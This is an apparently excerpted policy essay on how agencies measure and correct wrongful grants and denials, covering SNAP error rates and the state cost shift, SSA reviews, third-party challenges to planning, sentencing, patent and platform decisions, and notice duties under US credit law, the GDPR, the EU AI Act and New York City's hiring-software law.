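The error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, gives the example of a state that issues $10 million in a month. It pays $200,000 to ineligible households, overpays eligible ones by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000. Its error rate is 6%, not the 4% that would result from subtracting the underpayments. For eligible households, the formula ignores discrepancies of $58 a month or less in fiscal 2026.

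The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) announced in June that the national SNAP payment error rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. Overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points of this, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families*, which leaves 1.34 points for underpayments. About $1.3 billion of the total was therefore money that households should have received and didn't, although USDA presented the rate as evidence of waste.

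This rate does not include households that a state wrongly turns away. USDA measures errors in denials, terminations and suspensions separately, using the case and procedural error rate. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) reports a case and procedural error rate of 43.81% for fiscal 2024, with states ranging from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia.

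These figures count late letters, unclear notices and skipped steps as well as wrong decisions, so they are not rates of wrongful denial. In fiscal 2023 the national rate was 44.5%, but USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* shows that the decision itself was inaccurate in only 17% of cases. FRAC (2026) wrote in June that in states with rates above 50%, more than half of eligible people had wrongly lost or been refused benefits. But those rates include procedural faults, and they are shares of denials and terminations, not of everyone eligible.

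The measure misses other people who should have received help. FRAC notes that if an applicant can't reach a caseworker for the required interview, the state records a proper denial. One in three applicants fails to get benefits because of the process rather than ineligibility, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*. A reviewer who checks only whether the office followed its procedures will approve many of these denials. To find the wrongful ones, she would have to contact some of the applicants and learn whether they qualified.

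### A penalty for only one kind of error

States face financial penalties for a high payment error rate. A state with a high case and procedural error rate only has to write an improvement plan, and FRAC notes that Congress abolished the bonuses for low rates in 2018.

The budget law of July 2025 made payment errors far more expensive for states. From October 2027, they will have to pay part of the cost of benefits, depending on their payment error rate in an earlier year.

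| Payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

A 15% share would cost California about $1.9 billion a year. States with error rates above 13.33% can delay paying for up to two years. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state* estimates from fiscal 2025 rates that 35 states may owe something in the first year, although states can use their fiscal 2026 rate instead if it is better. Chance will decide some of the bills because the samples are too small to distinguish reliably between rates of 7.1% and 8.5%, according to Brookings' *The SNAP state cost shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*. A state with the higher rate would pay twice as much.

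FRAC observes that a state could avoid payment errors entirely by denying everyone. Corinth shows that denying only some people doesn't always lower the state's error rate. Enrolling a household lowers the rate if the household's expected error, as a share of its benefit, is below the state's current rate. A state with a 10% rate would therefore lower it by enrolling a retired couple on a fixed pension with an expected error of 1%, but raise it by enrolling a family whose irregular wages make the expected error 15%, even if the family plainly qualifies. A household with an expected error of 8% would lower a 10% rate but raise a 7% rate, so states have reason to avoid more eligible households as they approach the 6% target.

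Under the formula, underpaying someone already enrolled raises the error rate more than overpaying her by the same amount. If a state's only recipient should get $300, paying her $400 gives an error rate of 25% ($100/$400), while paying her $200 gives 50% ($100/$200). The same formula can thus encourage a state both to err toward overpaying recipients and to keep out people whose circumstances are hard to verify.

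The number of households on SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026, and by 50% in Arizona. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' October 2026 report, *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress' SNAP Cost Shift Approaches*, attributes the losses partly to the new financial pressure. It counts roughly 100 state bills responding to the law, many of which could make it harder for eligible families to get benefits.

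Corinth tested whether caseloads fell more in states under greater pressure to lower their error rates. The 33 states with fiscal 2024 error rates between 6% and 13.33% had the most to gain from improving. Their caseloads fell by an average of 10.3%, or 9.0% without Arizona, compared with 7.0% in states below 6% and 7.2% in states above 13.33%. These differences were not statistically significant, which is evidence against a simple link between pressure and falling caseloads, but the test cannot detect a response that all states shared. The law also expanded work requirements and restricted eligibility for some refugees, so we can't tell from a smaller caseload how many of the people who left still qualified.

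### Reviewing grants and denials alike

If reviewers check only grants, an official can appear more accurate by replacing wrongful grants with wrongful denials. Suppose a judge hears 100 claims. Sixty claimants plainly qualify and 20 plainly don't. Half of the remaining 20 qualify, but she can't tell which half. If she grants all 20, then 10 of her 80 grants are wrong, an error rate of 12.5%. If she refuses all 20, none of her 60 grants is wrong, but 10 of her 40 denials are. She makes ten errors either way, but reviewers who read only grants would see her error rate fall from 12.5% to zero.

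Choosing judges for review by the errors in their grants, as SSA did from 1982, was therefore fairer than choosing them by allowance rate, but it still gave judges an incentive to deny claims. An agency also needs to sample unappealed denials. At agency A or B, a sample of 1,000 would include about 80 wrongful denials, which the agency could reopen. The budget for this sample should be as secure as the budget for checking grants. In 1997, SSA proposed a standing sample of favorable decisions but planned to sample unappealed denials only "as resources permit".

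The same reviewers should apply the same standard to grants and denials. If they demand complete paperwork for a grant but accept any defensible reason for a denial, the two error rates can't be compared. Wrongful grants and wrongful denials should also count equally in an official's performance record.

The agency should publish both rates in the same units. SNAP reports one as a share of dollars and the other as a share of decisions. At agency A, 600 grants and 4,000 denials are wrong. A manager who saw only the first figure might tighten the rules, even though the agency wrongly refuses nearly seven people for each one it wrongly accepts. At agency B, where 6,000 grants are wrong, tightening the rules might be reasonable.

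An agency should not use grant rates to choose whose decisions to review. A judge may grant more because her claimants are sicker or bring better evidence. SSA's 1997 proposal barred using the decision-maker's identity to select error-prone cases for review before payment. An agency still has to deal with a judge who ignores the regulations, and SSA's *Quality Assurance Reviews* (2015) permits later reviews that focus on individuals or hearing offices. The fairest trigger for such a review is a high combined error rate in random samples of the judge's grants and denials.

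### Signs that a review has become pressure to refuse

| Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|
| Managers welcome a lower grant rate for its own sake | Hays described a fall in allowance rates as "good news" |
| Progress reports follow grant rates instead of errors | Several reports on the Bellmon Review tracked judges' allowance rates without mentioning quality |
| Officials can most easily leave the review by refusing more people | The SSA official who drafted the 5% standard recognized that it could lower allowance rates |
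| Only mistaken generosity has consequences for staff | Hays's "other steps" applied to judges whose grants the Council kept correcting |
| Applicants have to supply more proof, and nobody measures how many qualified people give up | Arizona increased its SNAP documentation requirements to bring its payment error rate below 6% |

An agency that sees these signs can measure the damage by re-deciding samples of grants and denials from before and after the review began. Suppose an office decides 100,000 similar applications each year. Before the review, it grants 60,000, 5% of them wrongly, and denies 40,000, 10% of them wrongly. Afterward, it grants 55,000, 2% of them wrongly, and denies 45,000, about 16% of them wrongly. The office now makes 1,900 fewer wrong grants each year but about 3,100 more wrongful denials.

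## Giving third parties a way to challenge decisions

Reviews like those at SSA depend on an authority checking its own favorable decisions. Third parties harmed by a decision can also point out mistakes, and they often know things the authority doesn't. A neighbor can see that a builder's plans leave out her kitchen window, and a rival company may own the old manual that proves an invention wasn't new. They can use that knowledge to challenge the decision only if the law gives them standing.

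Whoever sets up a channel for such challenges has to decide who may use it. Opening it to anyone catches the most errors, but also admits people who only want to hold up a competitor. Limiting it to people the authority has notified is simpler, but excludes anyone the authority missed. Requiring challengers to prove harm adds a preliminary dispute over who is harmed, and people with small losses will tend to lose it. A public body can bring challenges on everyone's behalf and screen out weak cases, but it may be short of staff or reluctant to embarrass another part of government.

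A reviewer can correct a foolish but lawful grant only if the permitted grounds let them reconsider the whole decision, not just whether the authority followed the law. A short deadline lets the subject rely on the decision, such as by starting to build, but it can pass before the harm appears. A high fee discourages people with weak cases, but also people with little money.

Four existing channels combine these choices differently.

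| Channel | Who may start a challenge | Grounds | Deadline | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning appeal, Ireland | Anyone who commented on the application | The planning merits | Four weeks from the decision | €220, after €20 for the comment |
| Unduly lenient sentence scheme, England and Wales | Anyone may ask, but only the Attorney General may refer the case | The sentence was lower than any judge could reasonably have chosen | 28 days from the sentence, under the 1988 Act | Free |
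| Inter partes review, US patents | Anyone except the patent's owner | Earlier patents or publications show that the invention was old or obvious | From nine months after the grant, but within a year of being sued | Tens of thousands of dollars in official fees, plus lawyers |
| Complaint under the EU's Digital Services Act | Anyone whose report of content a platform rejected | The content is illegal or breaks the platform's rules | At least six months from the decision | Free |

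### Neighbors in Ireland and England

In Ireland, any person or organization can comment on a planning application within five weeks of the local authority receiving it, according to the Oireachtas (2021), the Irish parliament. Commenting cost €20 when The Irish Times described the process in *We want to appeal our neighbour’s planning approval. Will it cost much?* According to Coimisiún Pleanála's *Make an appeal*, those who commented can then appeal the authority's decision to An Coimisiún Pleanála, the national planning commission. The commission, which replaced An Bord Pleanála in June 2025, decides the application afresh, and neighbors do not have to prove that they will lose money.

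Local authorities made 33,535 planning decisions in 2024, according to Bord Pleanála's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024* (2025), and people appealed 1,986 (5.9%) of them. The board decided 2,277 appeals that year, including many from earlier years. Third parties alone had brought 48% of the 2,277, and the board refused permission in 19% of those cases. Applicants who appealed refusals won permission 35% of the time. The board therefore overturned about 210 permissions on appeals by third parties and granted about 330 that local authorities had refused.

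In England, the first of those numbers would be zero, because neighbors have no right to appeal when a council grants planning permission (House of Commons Library, *Planning in England*). Applicants can appeal to the Planning Inspectorate (2026), which decided 15,195 planning cases in the year to June 2026 and allowed 31% of the main type of planning appeal between April and June. A neighbor can only ask a court for judicial review, usually within six weeks. The court will consider only whether the council acted lawfully, not whether the development is a good idea (Maldon District Council, *Is there a third party right of appeal if a planning permission*).

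Some of the 210 Irish permissions were surely mistakes, though not all, since competent planners can disagree about whether a house is too tall. Under the English rules, each would have stood unless a court found it unlawful.

In Ireland, people who don't hear of an application during the five weeks for comments can still miss the chance to appeal. Some can ask for special leave to appeal, for which An Coimisiún Pleanála charges €110, but the board received only 71 such requests in 2024.

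A narrower right might suit England. In June 2025, Labour MPs proposed letting third parties appeal when a council approves a development that conflicts with its own local plan. London Forum (2025), a civic group, supported the proposal, which would have let the government dismiss appeals that were "vexatious, frivolous or without substance". Parliament did not adopt it. Such a right would usefully cover approvals that look wrong under the council's own rules, but it would not help a neighbor if the council had misjudged a development that fits the plan.

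### Sentences that are too lenient

English law gives third parties more power to challenge prison sentences than to challenge permission for house extensions. Under the Criminal Justice Act 1988, anyone, not just the victim, can ask the Attorney General to review a Crown Court sentence for certain offenses, most of them serious. If government lawyers think the sentence was far too lenient, the Attorney General can refer the case to the Court of Appeal, which may increase the sentence.

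The court increases a sentence only if it falls outside the range that a judge, after considering everything relevant, could reasonably have thought appropriate. It is not enough that the court would have been stricter. In 2013 the broadcaster Stuart Hall was sentenced to 15 months for indecently assaulting girls. After members of the public complained, the court doubled his sentence to 30 months.

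The Attorney General turns away most requests, and the court increases the sentence in most of the cases that remain. The screening protects offenders from having to answer every complaint from a stranger. It also makes the success rate in court a poor measure of how often judges are too lenient, because the rate depends mainly on how cautiously the Attorney General selects cases.

The requests also can't show how many lenient sentences go unnoticed. People write in about famous defendants, but a sentence passed in an empty courtroom may prompt no letters, particularly if the victim doesn't know about the scheme. The Attorney General's office could estimate the number by reading a random sample of eligible sentences each year within the deadline, and could refer any that were plainly too low.

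### Competitors and patents

A company that gets rid of a bad patent also helps its rivals, who pay nothing. Suppose a patent on an obvious idea costs each of ten companies $300,000, and challenging it in court costs $2 million. Together the companies lose $3 million, but none has reason to sue alone. If they could challenge the patent through a procedure that cost $250,000, any one of them would gain by using it.

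*Balancing the Scales or Undercutting Quality Control?* (Miller, Faria Bernardes and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes challenges to patents as a public good. Congress created inter partes review in 2011 to make challenges cheaper. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal within the patent office, decided whether to hear each petition and, if it agreed, held a trial on whether the patent was valid. It agreed to hear more than 75% of petitions in the first year and 56% in 2020.

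The board could refuse to hear even a petition that was likely to succeed. Critics feared that these discretionary refusals would force companies back into expensive lawsuits, where many would settle and leave the bad patent in place. Miller and colleagues examined all 10,159 decisions on whether to hear petitions filed from 2013 to 2021. In 96% of the discretionary refusals, another proceeding over the same patent was already under way, in court or before the board. As refusals became more common, the share of challenged patents that eventually got a trial on their validity held steady, and so did the share of trials that patent owners lost.

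They conclude that the refusals mostly prevented duplication. That seems right for those years, although steady rates can't show whether more patents would have gone to trial without the refusals.

In 2025 the patent office began to refuse most petitions without considering whether the patents were valid. One new reason for refusal was that a patent was more than six years old and its owner had come to rely on it. In October the office's director, John Squires, announced that he alone would decide which petitions to hear, after consulting at least three of the board's judges. Miller and colleagues expect the broader refusals to weaken patent quality, because the office now turns away some petitions even when no other proceeding is pending.

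Patent owners need some certainty before they invest, but a company may have no reason to challenge an old patent until its owner threatens to sue, and by then the six years may have passed. The company can still argue in court that the patent is invalid, but that costs much more. Under Squires's announcement, the head of the office that grants patents also has sole authority to decide whether outsiders may challenge them there.

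### People who report online content

Platforms usually notify users whose posts they remove, and many have long let them appeal. People who reported a threatening post that the platform left up often had no comparable right. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to accept free complaints from users who post and people who report posts. Qualified staff must supervise the replies, so a platform can't leave them entirely to software. Users who are still dissatisfied can go to a certified dispute settlement body, although its decision doesn't bind the platform.

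Only people who reported the content can complain that the platform rejected their report. If a woman's former partner posts private photographs of her in a closed group, she can't see the post and so can't report it. Similarly, a person harmed by advice a chatbot gave someone else may never learn of the conversation.

The public record of moderation decisions is also one-sided. The Act requires platforms to send their reasons for removing or restricting content to a public database, but not their reasons for leaving content up. Researchers can sample the database for posts wrongly taken down, but cannot use it to find harmful posts wrongly left up. A platform should therefore sample its own rejected reports. It should also keep separate counts of the reversals won by people who reported posts and by people who wrote them, because a combined count could hide a fall in one group's reversals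 if the other's rose.

### Delay, and who does the objecting

Opponents of these channels argue that organized or wealthy people will use them to obstruct others. In *Neighbours will be a Plan B*, an essay on the website of England's Bar Council, Sadler recounts the objections that helped defeat earlier campaigns for third-party planning appeals. Critics said that appeals would only delay investment, since councils had already examined major developments carefully, and that neighbors could already object during consultation. Sadler thinks later planning reforms make these arguments hard to sustain.

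Irish appeals took 41 weeks on average in 2024, against a target of 18. A developer normally has to wait for the result before building. In about four out of five third-party appeals, the developer waited and still got permission, though sometimes with different conditions.

But neighbors did not cause most of that delay. The board received 1,956 appeals in 2020 and took 19 weeks on average to decide one. In 2023 it received only 4% more (2,035) but took 48 weeks, which it attributes to a shortage of board members. It recovered with more staff. Coimisiún Pleanála's *Stakeholder Engagement July 2026* (2026) reports that it met the 18-week target in 98% of the 2026 appeals it had disposed of by the end of June. That figure looks better than it should because no 2026 appeal could have been more than six months old. In England, where only applicants can appeal, the median case took 19 weeks in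 the year to June 2026.

The evidence about wealth is weaker. In Dún Laoghaire–Rathdown, an affluent area south of Dublin, people appealed 13.1% of planning decisions in 2024, compared with 8.5% in neighboring South Dublin and 1.8% in rural Monaghan. The board reversed 18% of the decisions it reviewed from Dún Laoghaire–Rathdown and 25% of those from South Dublin. These figures are consistent with residents of richer areas bringing more weak appeals. However, they combine appeals by neighbors and applicants, and the difference in reversal rates is small enough to be due to chance. A better test would compare the incomes of people who appeal with those of other people living near approved developments.

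Third parties also go to court after losing an appeal. RTÉ's *Rate of judicial reviews on downward trend, committee hears* (2026) reports 143 court challenges to the Irish commission's decisions in 2025. Third parties brought 81 of them, applicants 43 and landowners 19. The commission's legal fees were just under €11 million that year.

These cases can delay a lot of housing. By early July 2026, that year's court challenges had contested permissions for 2,086 homes and refusals of another 651. But some had merit. Of the 61 challenges that ended in 2026, An Coimisiún Pleanála lost eight and conceded another eight, so about a quarter succeeded. The commission counts the 20 that were withdrawn among its own successes because its decisions stayed in force.

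Abolishing the €220 appeal would mainly stop poorer neighbors from objecting, because wealthy ones can afford to go to court. Raising the fee to €2,000 would have a similar effect, since it would deter a poor person with a strong case but not a rich person with a weak one.

Rules aimed at bad challenges are fairer. The Digital Services Act requires platforms, after a warning, to stop processing reports and complaints for a time from people who frequently submit plainly unfounded ones. The UK government's *Judicial Review Reforms Beyond Nationally Significant Infrastructure* explains that someone with a meritless case against major infrastructure in England now gets one attempt to bring it instead of three.

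No filter helps places where nobody objects. If a planning authority receives many challenges from one district and almost none from another, it should sample approvals from both. Its inspectors may find just as many bad decisions in the district with few challenges.

### Why US courts hear the regulated party more readily

U.S. federal courts will not hear a case unless the person bringing it has been injured. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult wildlife officials about projects that might harm protected species. The government had decided that this duty did not apply to projects abroad, and an environmental group sued.

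Two of the group's members had traveled to Egypt and Sri Lanka, where American-funded projects threatened crocodiles, elephants and leopards. Both said they meant to return, but neither had a definite plan. The Court held that this was not enough. A challenger must show an injury that is concrete, particular to her, and either actual or imminent. She must also show that the decision caused the injury and that a ruling in her favor would probably remedy it.

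The regulated company can usually show all this easily. If an environmental agency gives a factory a strict permit, the factory can point to the cost of complying. If the permit is too lax, a resident downwind has to prove that the smoke reaches her, that it has harmed her or soon will, and that a stricter permit would help. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in the Court's opinion that standing is "substantially more difficult" to establish when someone complains about the government's regulation of somebody else, or its failure to regulate.

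Congress had tried to avoid the problem by writing into the Act that "any person" could sue to enforce it. The Court ruled that Congress could not let people sue if they shared only the public's general interest in seeing the law obeyed. Scalia reasoned that the Constitution gives the president the job of enforcing the law, and that judges would take over that job if anyone could sue. Voters who think an agency is too lenient can complain to Congress or elect a different president.

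This is a respectable argument about the role of judges, but elections are a poor way to correct a single permit. An agency that expects lawsuits only from the companies it regulates has reason to be lenient with them, and its case law may gradually come to favor them, as Masur argues patent law did. Justice Anthony Kennedy joined most of Scalia's opinion but took a less restrictive view in a separate one. He thought Congress could create new legal injuries if it identified the harm and the people entitled to sue.

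The rule can also let only one side appeal to court, even when anyone can bring a challenge before the agency. Consumer Watchdog, a nonprofit group, used a forerunner of inter partes review to challenge a patent on human embryonic stem cells. The patent office upheld the patent, and in 2014 the Federal Circuit refused to hear the group's appeal because the decision had not injured the group. If the group had won, the patent's owner could have appealed. A legislature that lets anyone challenge a decision before an agency should therefore check who can appeal the agency's ruling to court. If only one side can, the agency's errors in that side's favor will still go unappealed.

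### Harm that belongs to no one in particular

Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, argues in *Beyond the Individual* (2021) that European law relies too much on individuals to object to harmful uses of AI. She distinguishes three kinds of harm. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person, and collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group. Societal harm damages an interest that everyone shares, such as democracy, equality or the rule of law, and adding up individual people's losses doesn't account for it.

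A campaign might use AI to send each voter a different misleading message. One voter may not realize hers was misleading, another may have planned to vote the same way anyway, and a third may have agreed to receive the messages. None of them has much of a case, even though the messages made the election less fair.

Smuha gives several reasons why we can't rely on individuals to expose such harms. People may not know that anyone used AI on them, the loss to each may be too small to matter legally, and some may be content with a system that is bad for everyone else. These reasons apply equally to human officials' errors that no one appeals.

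She borrows her remedies from environmental law, which has long dealt with pollution of air that no one owns. Organizations would have to assess the effects of an AI system and invite public comment. Independent bodies would gather and publish information about its effects on society. People would also have the right to get information, take part in decisions about AI, and go to court, without having to prove personal harm.

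The comparison with pollution has limits because damage to democracy has no agreed unit of measurement, as sulfur in the air does, and opponents of a policy could present their disagreement as a societal harm. The proposal would work best where lawmakers define the harm in advance, for example as a gap in approval rates that an agency has to explain. A right to sue without personal harm would also conflict with *Lujan* in American federal courts. Public monitoring would avoid this problem because an agency doesn't need an injured plaintiff to collect statistics.

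### Challenging the system instead of the decision

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, makes a similar argument about social media in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022). In her view, the decisions that matter most come before rules are applied to individual posts, when a company designs its software, sets its priorities and decides how many mistakes of each kind to accept. She considers it misleading to picture a platform as a kind of court that judges one post after another, a picture that leads many reformers to demand notice, reasons and an appeal for every user.

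Suppose a program estimates the probability that a post breaks the rules, and the platform removes every post that scores above 80%. Each day the platform wrongly removes 10,000 posts and leaves up 50,000 that break the rules. If it lowers the cutoff to 70%, it might wrongly remove 25,000 and leave up 30,000 that break the rules. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the posts contain and how much harm they do. A user who appeals can get her own post back, but she can't contest the cutoff, and restoring her post won't change it.

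Douek wants regulators to look at the system itself. Her proposals include separating the staff who enforce the rules from those who lobby governments or pursue growth, since a company may otherwise be lenient with a powerful politician. She would also have platforms record outside pressure on their decisions and publish regular plans and reports, so that outsiders could compare what the platforms promised with what they did.

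A company could satisfy many of these demands with paperwork, much as the Board of Veterans' Appeals published high accuracy rates while its quality reviews made no measurable difference. System oversight therefore needs someone outside the company to choose and check samples of actual decisions. System oversight also doesn't help a person who has just lost an account, so it can't replace individual appeals.

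### What groups and statistics can find

A complaint on behalf of a group can make a small loss worth pursuing. The United Kingdom's Enterprise Act 2002 lets certain consumer organizations make a "super-complaint" to the competition regulator about a feature of a market that significantly harms consumers. The regulator must respond within 90 days. In 2018 the charity Citizens Advice made a super-complaint that companies were charging loyal customers more than new ones for services such as insurance and broadband. It estimated that this cost customers a total of £4.1 billion a year.

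From January 2022, the UK's financial regulator banned insurers from charging renewing home and motor customers more than equivalent new ones. An individual customer would have struggled to complain about the higher price. She had agreed to it, might not have known what new customers paid, and would have recovered only a modest amount. Even a successful claim would not have changed anyone else's premium.

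Some rights that let organizations complain still depend on finding an individual who wants to. Under the Digital Services Act, for example, a user can appoint a nonprofit to complain for her. The GDPR also allows EU countries to let such organizations complain without anyone's instructions. That option matters most when the people affected don't know about a decision. But an organization might choose complaints that please its donors, or a government might give the right to complain only to organizations it finds agreeable.

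Statistics can show unfairness that no single file would reveal, as with the hospital algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs. Suppose a housing agency's software approves 50% of applicants from one ethnic group and 40% from another. If a lawyer collects 20 files from each group and finds ten approvals in one and eight in the other, the difference could easily be luck. If the lawyer collects 2,000 files from each and finds 1,000 approvals in one and 800 in the other, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance.

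The gap alone doesn't prove that the software is unfair, because the applicants' circumstances may differ, and it doesn't show which decisions are wrong. The agency could find out by re-deciding random samples of grants and denials from both groups. If it finds that the software refused 200 qualified people in the second group, it should reopen their applications. But it might instead find that the second group's results are right and that 200 of the first group's 1,000 approvals are wrong, which appeals would never have exposed.

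Such comparisons require the agency to know which group each applicant belongs to. Many agencies don't record ethnicity or disability, sometimes to prevent discrimination. They can instead invite a random sample of applicants to answer a confidential survey and have a separate team link the answers to the outcomes, so that the officials who decide applications never see the answers. If refused applicants are less likely to respond, the team will need to follow up with some of them before it trusts the result.

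## Reaching people who do not know a decision was made

A consumer group or a statistician can act for people who don't know that anyone decided against them. Lawmakers have mostly preferred to have someone tell these people so they can act for themselves. How much telling them helps depends on what they don't know.

| What the person knows | Example | What notice can do |
|---|---|---|
| Not even that there was a decision | A credit bureau marks her file as a possible match for a terrorist | Tell her, unless the decision has to stay secret |
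| The outcome, but not that software shaped it | A program ranks her job application last, and she gets a standard rejection | Tell her about the software, though she also needs reasons |
| Nothing about the opportunity she lost | An advertising system shows a job mainly to men | Very little |

Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car in California in 2011, but the dealer refused to sell to him because an alert on Ramirez's credit report linked him to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, the credit bureau, had compared only first and last names. Ramirez learned of the alert because the dealer told him. If TransUnion had written to him the day it added the alert, he could have disputed it before it harmed him.

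People who know the outcome of a decision but not the software's part in it may look for the mistake in the wrong place. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people who defend poor clients in US criminal courts or help those who do. Many police departments treat a facial recognition match as a lead, not as grounds for arrest, so a match can start an investigation without becoming evidence at the trial. The defendant knows that the police arrested her but may not know that a program picked out her face. Even a defendant who knows about a program may not get a ruling on whether it works. Several interviewees complained that when a judge let them examine a forensic program closely, prosecutors and software companies withdrew the evidence, which helps the client but leaves the court with no reason to rule on the program.

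Telling people that a decision was made is nearly useless if they never saw what they lost. The economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran a Facebook advertisement for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and asked for it to be shown to both men and women. Over 20% more men than women saw it, largely because other advertisers pay more to reach young women. No woman could have noticed this from her own screen, and a daily message listing the thousands of advertisements she had not seen would not have helped her. The researchers found the gap in the totals that Facebook gives advertisers. Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed to a better remedy for this kind of loss than any notice in 2022, when it settled a US government lawsuit over housing advertisements. It agreed to compare the people who saw each advertisement with the people eligible to see it, to narrow the differences,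 and to let an outside reviewer check the results.

### What the main notice laws require

| Law | Who must be told | When | Which decisions escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | People whose credit applications the lender refuses | Within 30 days of a complete application | Those about people who never applied |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | People whom a company turns down because of an outside bureau's report | With the refusal and, for jobs, also before it | Those based on the company's own information |
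| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | People whose data an organization uses for fully automated decisions with serious effects | On collecting the data, or within a month if the data came from elsewhere | Those in which a human takes a real part |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Anyone who asks | Within a month of the request, as a rule | The same, plus those nobody thinks to ask about |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(11) | People about whom a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions | No deadline, but the duty starts on December 2, 2027 | Those made with unlisted systems and many older ones |
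| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People who ask about a decision that they think harmed them | On request, since August 2, 2026 | Those whose subjects don't know that AI took part |

The American rules for background checks come closest to what a person needs. An employer who plans to reject someone because of a bureau's report must first send her the report, which is the evidence against her, and a summary of her rights. If the report wrongly lists a stranger's burglary conviction, she can point out the mistake while the job is still open. Only people who have a reason to read the notice receive it.

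But the rule depends on where the information came from. An employer that runs its own software on the application form owes a rejected applicant nothing under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Software that an outside company runs for many employers is harder to classify. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau advised that the Act can cover scores that outside companies compute about workers and applicants, but it withdrew the advice in May 2025.

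Credit notices must give the main reasons for a refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. They don't have to mention software, but that may not matter much, since "your debts are too high for your income" is easier to check than "a computer helped to decide." The larger gap comes before anyone applies. Lenders buy lists of people whose credit files meet certain conditions and send them offers. People left off a list get no notice, because they haven't applied for anything.

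### Why a European can wait years for a useful notice

Under the GDPR, an organization that makes fully automated decisions about people must tell them so when it collects their data, usually in a privacy policy. It has no general duty to notify them again when the software makes a decision. Someone who opened a bank account in 2022 may have received the only required notice four years before the bank's software refused her a loan.

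As Aler Tubella and colleagues point out, the right to contest in Article 22 covers only fully automated decisions. The duty to disclose such decisions has the same limit. An organization can therefore avoid both by having an employee approve each result, as long as the employee does more than click a button. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the bureau's score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. In a 2025 case that began when a phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month, the court ruled that people who ask must get an intelligible account of how the system actually used their data.

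The AI Act fills some of the gap because it also covers decisions that a human makes with a system's help. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the organization using the system, not its developer, must give explanations, and that Article 86 does not cover safety components in roads, utilities and critical digital networks. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, the placing of targeted job advertisements, credit scoring and public benefits, but not car insurance. A company could tell the people who saw a job advertisement that AI had selected them, but the Act doesn't explain how the company would inform those who didn't see it.

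In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the rules for high-risk systems on this list, including Article 26(11), from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it still applies from the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets out. For the 16 months between those dates, a rejected applicant can ask what part AI played in the decision, but the Act does not require the employer to tell her that AI was involved.

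Even that right may not apply yet. The amended Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that entered service before December 2027 only if the systems' design changes significantly after that date. Read literally, it doesn't yet give anyone a right to an explanation from companies using today's systems. A court might still recognize the right, since lawmakers didn't change the date Article 86 takes effect.

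The exemption for older systems will also last. Under the amending regulation, once one unit of a system is lawfully on the market, further units of the same design share the exemption. An employer could probably buy a 2026 hiring program in 2029 and not have to notify applicants under Article 26(11), provided the developer had not significantly changed the program. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to make their older systems comply.

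An organization can still tell people sooner. If it does, it should count the appeal deadline from the day the person learns of the decision, because she can't use a right to appeal that expires before then.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires employers to notify candidates at least ten business days before using an automated tool to assess them. The notice must list the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess and let candidates request a different selection process, though the employer doesn't have to agree. Employers must also have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by race, ethnicity and sex, and publish a summary of the results. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but it has relied on complaints to find violations.

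The employer can give the notice in a job posting or on the careers page of its website. It doesn't have to tell a rejected applicant that the tool gave her a low score. The law covers only people who apply for a particular job, so a recruiter who uses software to search a database of résumés has no legal duty under it to the people the software passes over.

Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a tool counts only if its output is the sole factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides conclusions drawn from other evidence, including human judgment. An employer that believes its recruiters give the tool's score slightly less weight than the interview has no duty to publish anything. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that a search of 391 employers' websites found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to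 applicants. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the other employers broke the law, used no such tool, or had decided that their tool did not count.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received two complaints in that time, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). It also reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

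The 17 potential violations are unproven, and one company may account for several of them. They do not show that half of the city's employers break the law. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, note that the department took the 32 names from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union publications that listed companies that had posted audits. Employers that posted nothing were left out, and their record may be worse. The comparison is still damaging because both sets of reviewers looked at the same companies and the potential problems concerned basic matters such as the auditor's independence and the data behind the results.

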